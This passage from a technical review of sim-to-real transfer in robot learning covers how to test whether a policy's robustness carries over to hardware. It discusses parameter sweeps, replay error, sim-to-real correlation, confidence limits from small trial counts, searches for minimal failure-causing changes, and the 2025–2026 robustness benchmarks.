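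The hardware test described earlier did include such effects. In five trials per condition, the adapted policy succeeded four times with the load and all five times on oil, while the original, narrowly randomized policy failed every trial. Dai and colleagues report no hardware scores for wide randomization, rapid motor adaptation or identification. The learned model clearly helped a failing policy succeed, but nobody has shown that it beats these less demanding alternatives on the real robot.

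### The cost of real data

Data from the real robot is hardest to collect in the conditions where the policy most needs correcting. Dai and colleagues needed half an hour of walking in conditions where the original policy failed every trial. They collected it with earlier versions of that policy and versions with moderate random noise, chosen to keep the robot controllable. Their next goal is to make data collection safer. A small biped can fall repeatedly if someone is there to catch it, but for a heavier machine, collecting the data could cost more than the improved policy is worth.

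An arm fixed to a table is easier to protect. Schneider and colleagues limited the air pressure so that no joint could reach the end of its range, and slowed the commands whenever a joint moved too fast.

Each correction also depends on the conditions under which its data were recorded. Dai and colleagues made separate recordings for the load and for the oil, and a model adapted to oil can't be assumed to be accurate on ice. Schneider and colleagues found that jerky policies transferred poorly because the recorded movements had been smooth. Their network did tolerate a 54 g ball swinging from the 107 g end of the arm, although the recordings didn't include the ball. They expect much larger loads to require new recordings with weights attached.

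Models based on physical equations can be more accurate than neural networks outside the range of the recorded data. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion for a Heavy Hydraulic Robot Using an Actuator Model* (2026), the proposed actuator model predicted joint torques more accurately than three kinds of neural network in all five walking tests. The paper attributes this to the networks' difficulty with data unlike those in their training set.

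Recordings also go out of date. The tendons of the muscle-driven arm stretch and its printed parts deform, so Schneider and colleagues have to collect new data and retrain the network regularly.

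## Measuring whether robustness carries over to hardware

Engineers can test a policy by changing a simulator's parameters or by running the policy on the robot. Simulated tests can cover thousands of conditions, but only conditions the simulator can represent. Hardware tests include the real physics, but they are more expensive and often consist of a few dozen trials or fewer.

### Parameter sweeps

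A parameter sweep runs a finished policy in simulators with altered physical parameters. Many sweeps, including RAPO's, change one parameter at a time. For five parameters with five values each, this takes 21 settings, while testing every combination would take 3,125.

A sweep that changes one parameter at a time can miss failures that happen only when two parameters change together. Suppose a robot's motors can lift 1.5 times its weight. It can still stand if it becomes 30% heavier, or if its motors become 20% weaker. If both happen, it can't stand, because it weighs 1.3 times its original weight and its motors can lift only 1.2 times that weight.

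In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) changed five parameters together. They trained three algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks, either without randomization or with one of four increasingly wide randomization ranges. They tested the policies in two fixed sets of 15 simulators. The first set stayed close to the nominal model, with masses within 15% of their original values. In the second set, every parameter was further off, with masses 15 to 30% above or below nominal.

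No training range was consistently best. The two widest ranges covered the whole second set but did not consistently beat the narrower ones. In a task where a simulated finger spins a hinged object, the narrowest range did well on the second set without covering any of it. Each score comes from the best of six training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

Joint changes also take a policy outside its training range much more often than single changes do. For each parameter, the second-narrowest range covers between a third and a half of the values in the second test set. If the draws are independent and uniform, only about 1% of the simulators in that set have all five parameters inside the range.

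### Transfer to a second simulator

A parameter sweep keeps the simulator's equations the same, whereas running the policy in a different physics engine changes how the simulator calculates contacts and motion. This can expose a policy that relies on a quirk of the first engine. Hamed and colleagues suggest this test as a possible step before testing on hardware.

Success in a second simulator is limited evidence that a policy will work on hardware, because both simulators can omit the same physics. If neither includes motor lag, the test doesn't measure how well the policy handles it. Engineers can make the test stricter by adding a suspected effect, such as a 20-millisecond lag, to the second simulator only.

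### Replay error

Replay error uses the whole-trajectory comparison from system identification to test a finished simulator. The program replays the recorded commands and calculates

$$\mathcal E_{\text{replay}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|s_t^{\text{sim}}-s_t^{\text{real}}\big\|^2$$

where *T* is the number of steps. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend this measure when running a new policy on the robot would be too expensive or dangerous, and they regard a high value as a strong sign of a large reality gap.

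That interpretation is unreliable for a robot that has to balance. Suppose its mass is 0.3 metres above its point of support and a sensor misreads its initial lean by 0.1 degrees. Even in a perfect simulator, the replayed lean is wrong by about 0.9 degrees after half a second and by 15 degrees after a second. The recorded commands cannot correct the error because they were responses to the real robot's lean, not the simulated one. Replaying the commands in short segments reduces this problem.

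A low replay error can also mislead, because a recording of slow walking would show little of a motor's lag. For the lagging motor described earlier, the torque error that remains after fitting is 12% of the command when the leg swings once a second and 50% when it shakes eight times a second. The replay error also depends on the units used, since a position error of 10 cm adds 0.01 to the sum of squared errors in metres and 100 in centimetres.

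Even a better replay doesn't guarantee a better policy, as the humanoid experiments by Gao and colleagues showed.

### Correlation between simulated and real scores

Engineers often use a simulator to choose between policies, and for this purpose it only has to put them in the right order. The sim-to-real correlation coefficient, which Aljalbout and colleagues attribute to Kadian and colleagues, measures how well simulated scores track real ones across *N* policies:

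$$\text{SRCC}=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2\;\sum_i v_i^2}},\qquad u_i=x_i-\bar x,\quad v_i=y_i-\bar y$$

Here *xᵢ* and *yᵢ* are the simulated and real scores of policy *i*, x̄ and ȳ are the averages over the policies, and *uᵢ* and *vᵢ* are the differences from those averages. A value of 1 means the real scores rise exactly linearly with the simulated ones, and a value near 0 means the simulated scores are of little use for predicting the real ones.

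The following invented success rates show why the average score is not enough.

| Policy | Real robot | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| B | 65% | 80% | 45% |
| C | 85% | 70% | 65% |
| D | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Average | 75% | 75% | 55% |
| Correlation with real scores | | −0.71 | 1.00 |

Simulator 1's average is exactly right, but an engineer who relied on it would choose policy A and get 70% instead of 85%. Simulator 2 underestimates every policy by 20 points but still ranks the best one first.

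The correlation coefficient depends heavily on which policies the engineers include. If they add a fifth policy that scores zero everywhere, Simulator 1's correlation rises from −0.71 to 0.87, even though the simulator still ranks the four useful policies badly. A high correlation across a mix of good and useless policies is therefore weak evidence that a simulator can identify the better of two good ones.

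Too few real trials have the opposite effect, lowering the measured correlation. If the engineers tested many policies ten times each, and the policies' real success rates were spread like those in the table, chance would lower even a perfect simulator's measured correlation to about 0.5.

### How much a few hardware trials can show

The success rate on hardware is the most direct evidence of transfer. Aljalbout and colleagues caution that it does not show where or why a policy fails, and that two policies with the same rate can differ in robustness. For example, two robots may both succeed in crossing a room, even though one walks steadily and the other nearly falls at every step.

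The small number of trials also limits the conclusions. Four successes in five trials give an observed success rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 28% to 99.5%. The lower limit is the true rate at which four or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which four or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

A test without any crashes also leaves room for a substantial crash rate. If each run has an independent probability *p* of a crash, the chance of 20 runs without one is (1 − *p*)²⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

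$$p=1-0.05^{1/20}\approx0.14$$

The engineers can say with 95% confidence only that the crash rate is below about 14%. To lower this limit to 1%, they would need 299 runs without a crash.

Small tests are better at detecting large improvements than at measuring success rates. If the two policies in the loaded bipedal trials were equally good, a split as uneven as four successes to none would occur about one time in 21. Detecting smaller differences takes far more trials, such as about 200 per policy to reliably distinguish a success rate of 80% from one of 90%.

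More trials of one trained policy do not show how well its training method works in general. If success rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average of three runs has a standard error of almost 9 points, even with a thousand trials per policy.

Published comparisons rarely report enough to judge this variation. For each of 185 robot-learning papers, He and Xu graded one claim about transfer. In 145 papers, the comparison isolated the effect of whatever was transferred, but only 15 of those papers also reported how much the results varied. He and Xu found no independent replication that met their definition. They selected the papers for relevance, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field.

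### Searching for the smallest change that causes failure

Varying all the parameters together at random rarely finds the worst combinations. If a robot fails only when each of five parameters is in the most harmful tenth of its range, random sampling finds the failure about once in 100,000 attempts. A directed search can find such combinations with fewer simulations.

*Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) defines a controller's tolerance as the largest set of parameter changes under which no possible run violates a requirement. The paper expresses the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about behaviour over time, such as "the lean always stays below 0.5 radians". Each run then has a margin by which it meets or misses the requirement. In this example, a peak lean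 of 0.3 radians gives a margin of 0.2, while a peak of 0.6 gives a margin of −0.1, so the run fails.

Calculating the whole tolerance set is intractable for a neural network in a random environment, so the method looks for the failure closest to the nominal parameters δ₀:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\|\delta-\delta_0\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_{\text{runs}}\;\text{margin}(\delta)<0$$

The search has two layers:

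1. The upper layer proposes a set of changed parameters δ.
2. The lower layer searches for the run with the smallest margin under those parameters.
3. The upper layer uses that margin and the distance from δ₀ to choose the next proposals.

Both layers use CMA-ES, the evolutionary search described earlier. Optionally, the method also compares the worst run under the changed parameters with the worst run under the nominal ones. In a test with a simulated car, two parameter changes had similar distances (0.190 and 0.184) and margins (0.130 and 0.125), but their runs had similarities of 0.900 and 0.995 to the nominal run. The search favours the first change because its run differs more from the nominal one and so may be closer to failure.

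Zhang and colleagues compared this method with existing tools that search for the parameters and the failing run at the same time. They allowed each search up to 10,000 simulations and repeated it three times. In the four systems where both methods found failures, the basic two-layer search found failures that were 1% to 29% closer. In a simulated lunar lander, the simultaneous search found no failure, while the two-layer search found one at a distance of 0.026. An unsuccessful search is therefore poor evidence that a controller is safe. Adding the optional comparison of runs led to even closer failures in four of the six systems but worse results in the other two.

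The search is most useful if its distances reflect how accurately the engineers know each parameter. Zhang and colleagues look for small changes because these are more likely in practice, but a 10% error is much more likely in friction than in the mass of a part that the engineers have weighed. Dividing each change by the uncertainty in that parameter would put changes in friction and mass on a comparable scale.

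### What formal guarantees cover

A formal guarantee can cover untested conditions, but only if its assumptions hold. The guarantees described earlier for robust Markov decision processes, SPiDR and adaptive control all assume limits on the real model error, which simulation alone cannot confirm. A guarantee can also omit the most important outcome. For example, it may limit a controller's estimation error but not the robot's falls.

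Engineers can also obtain a statistical guarantee for a policy too complex to analyse. If the policy passes in all 299 independently drawn simulators, they can say with 95% confidence that it would fail in fewer than 1% of simulators drawn in the same way. The guarantee holds for any policy and any number of parameters, but it covers only the simulators, not the robot. If every simulator omits the motor lag, for example, testing in more of them will not show whether the policy can tolerate that lag.

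The engineers must also choose the policy before they draw the test simulators. Suppose they have 20 policies that each fail in 1% of simulators, and they test each on 299 fresh draws. The chance that at least one passes every test is about 64%, and reporting only that policy would make it look safer than it is.

### Benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing methods on more than 60 simulated tasks, in which users can disturb the robot's sensing, its commands or its surroundings. The performance of the standard algorithm PPO fell quickly as noise increased, especially when the noise appeared only after training. False sensor readings chosen by a language model reduced its performance more than random ones.

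Gu and colleagues tested different robust methods on different tasks, so their results do not give an overall ranking. In one comparison, a door's position and handle height changed together. RSC, which trains on altered data to remove misleading correlations, performed better than two other robust methods.

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, comes closer to ranking the methods. It tested 14 robust and six standard algorithms under 220 simulated changes, with five training runs per method and 20 episodes per condition. On its scale, 0 is usually the score of a random policy and 100 is that of a strong reference. The robust methods scored an average of 10.3 points higher than the standard ones under the smallest changes and 5.1 points higher under the largest.

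Part of that lead comes from stronger underlying algorithms. Where possible, the table compares each robust method with the same algorithm without the robust addition. Online methods learn by interacting with a simulator, and offline methods learn from a fixed recording.

| Type of method | Methods compared | Average gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Online, with altered or disturbed simulators | 2 | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) |
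| Online, with a changed learning procedure | 3 | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) |
| Offline, with a changed learning procedure | 1 | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) |
| Offline, with a model that generates possible futures | 3 | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) |
| Offline, with altered data | 1 | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) |

The first row includes domain randomization and RARL. The intervals of the two online groups overlap widely, so the benchmark does not show which group is better.

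The best method also depended on the type of change. In separate tests on a simulated one-legged hopper, domain randomization did best under changed dynamics and delayed commands. ATLA-SA, which trains against an adversary that falsifies sensor readings, did best under sensor errors and, more surprisingly, under altered commands. It trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO, and had a memory of the last 100 steps. The longer training and the memory may have contributed as much to its lead as the adversary did.

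Combined changes were much harder. Chen and colleagues changed the hopper's friction, mass and motor strength, and added pushes, noisy commands and delays. The strongest online and offline policies both fell below half their normal scores. A delay of only 8 to 16 milliseconds alone reduced the score by about two thirds.

A high task score also doesn't rule out unsafe behaviour. Policies trained with SPiDR and with ordinary domain randomization each got a simulated arm to open a drawer in about 99.6% of episodes. The SPiDR policy kept the strain on the joint limits within a set budget in 84% of episodes, while the ordinary policy never did. This is unsurprising, because only SPiDR's training included the budget.

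Neither benchmark scores policies on real robots, but RobustRLlib uses hardware logs to judge how realistic two of its simulated disturbances are. A real two-armed robot had a command delay of 83 milliseconds and command noise of 0.020 radians, which correspond to the second of four severity levels. This makes the simulated test more relevant to that robot, but it doesn't show that the methods would rank the same on hardware.

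### Matching the test to the mismatch

Parameter perturbations are the easiest mismatch to test on hardware because engineers can create them deliberately, by attaching known weights, changing the floor and weakening the motors, separately and together. They should also make some changes while the robot is moving, since a policy that copes with a constant load may still fall when the load changes. Sweeping these parameters in simulation helps find the most dangerous combinations to try.

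Measuring how identification error affects a policy requires repeating the whole process, from recording the robot to training the policy, because a hundred trials of a policy based on one recording test only one set of estimation errors. Repetition is easier in a simulator with hidden parameters, as in Rizvi and Tomar's pendulum experiment, but that setting usually excludes structural mismatch. Engineers can also search for the parameter values closest to the estimate at which the policy fails, and check whether they fall inside the estimate's confidence set. If they do, the data are consistent with a robot on which the policy fails.

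Testing robustness to structural mismatch requires running the policy under physics that its training simulator lacked. Engineers can add a suspected effect to a second simulator, but only the real robot includes the effects nobody thought of. To attribute a success on hardware to a learned correction, they also need to test, on the same robot, policies trained with fitted parameters and policies trained with randomization. They should alternate between the policies during testing, because otherwise the last one tested may run with hotter motors and a weaker battery.
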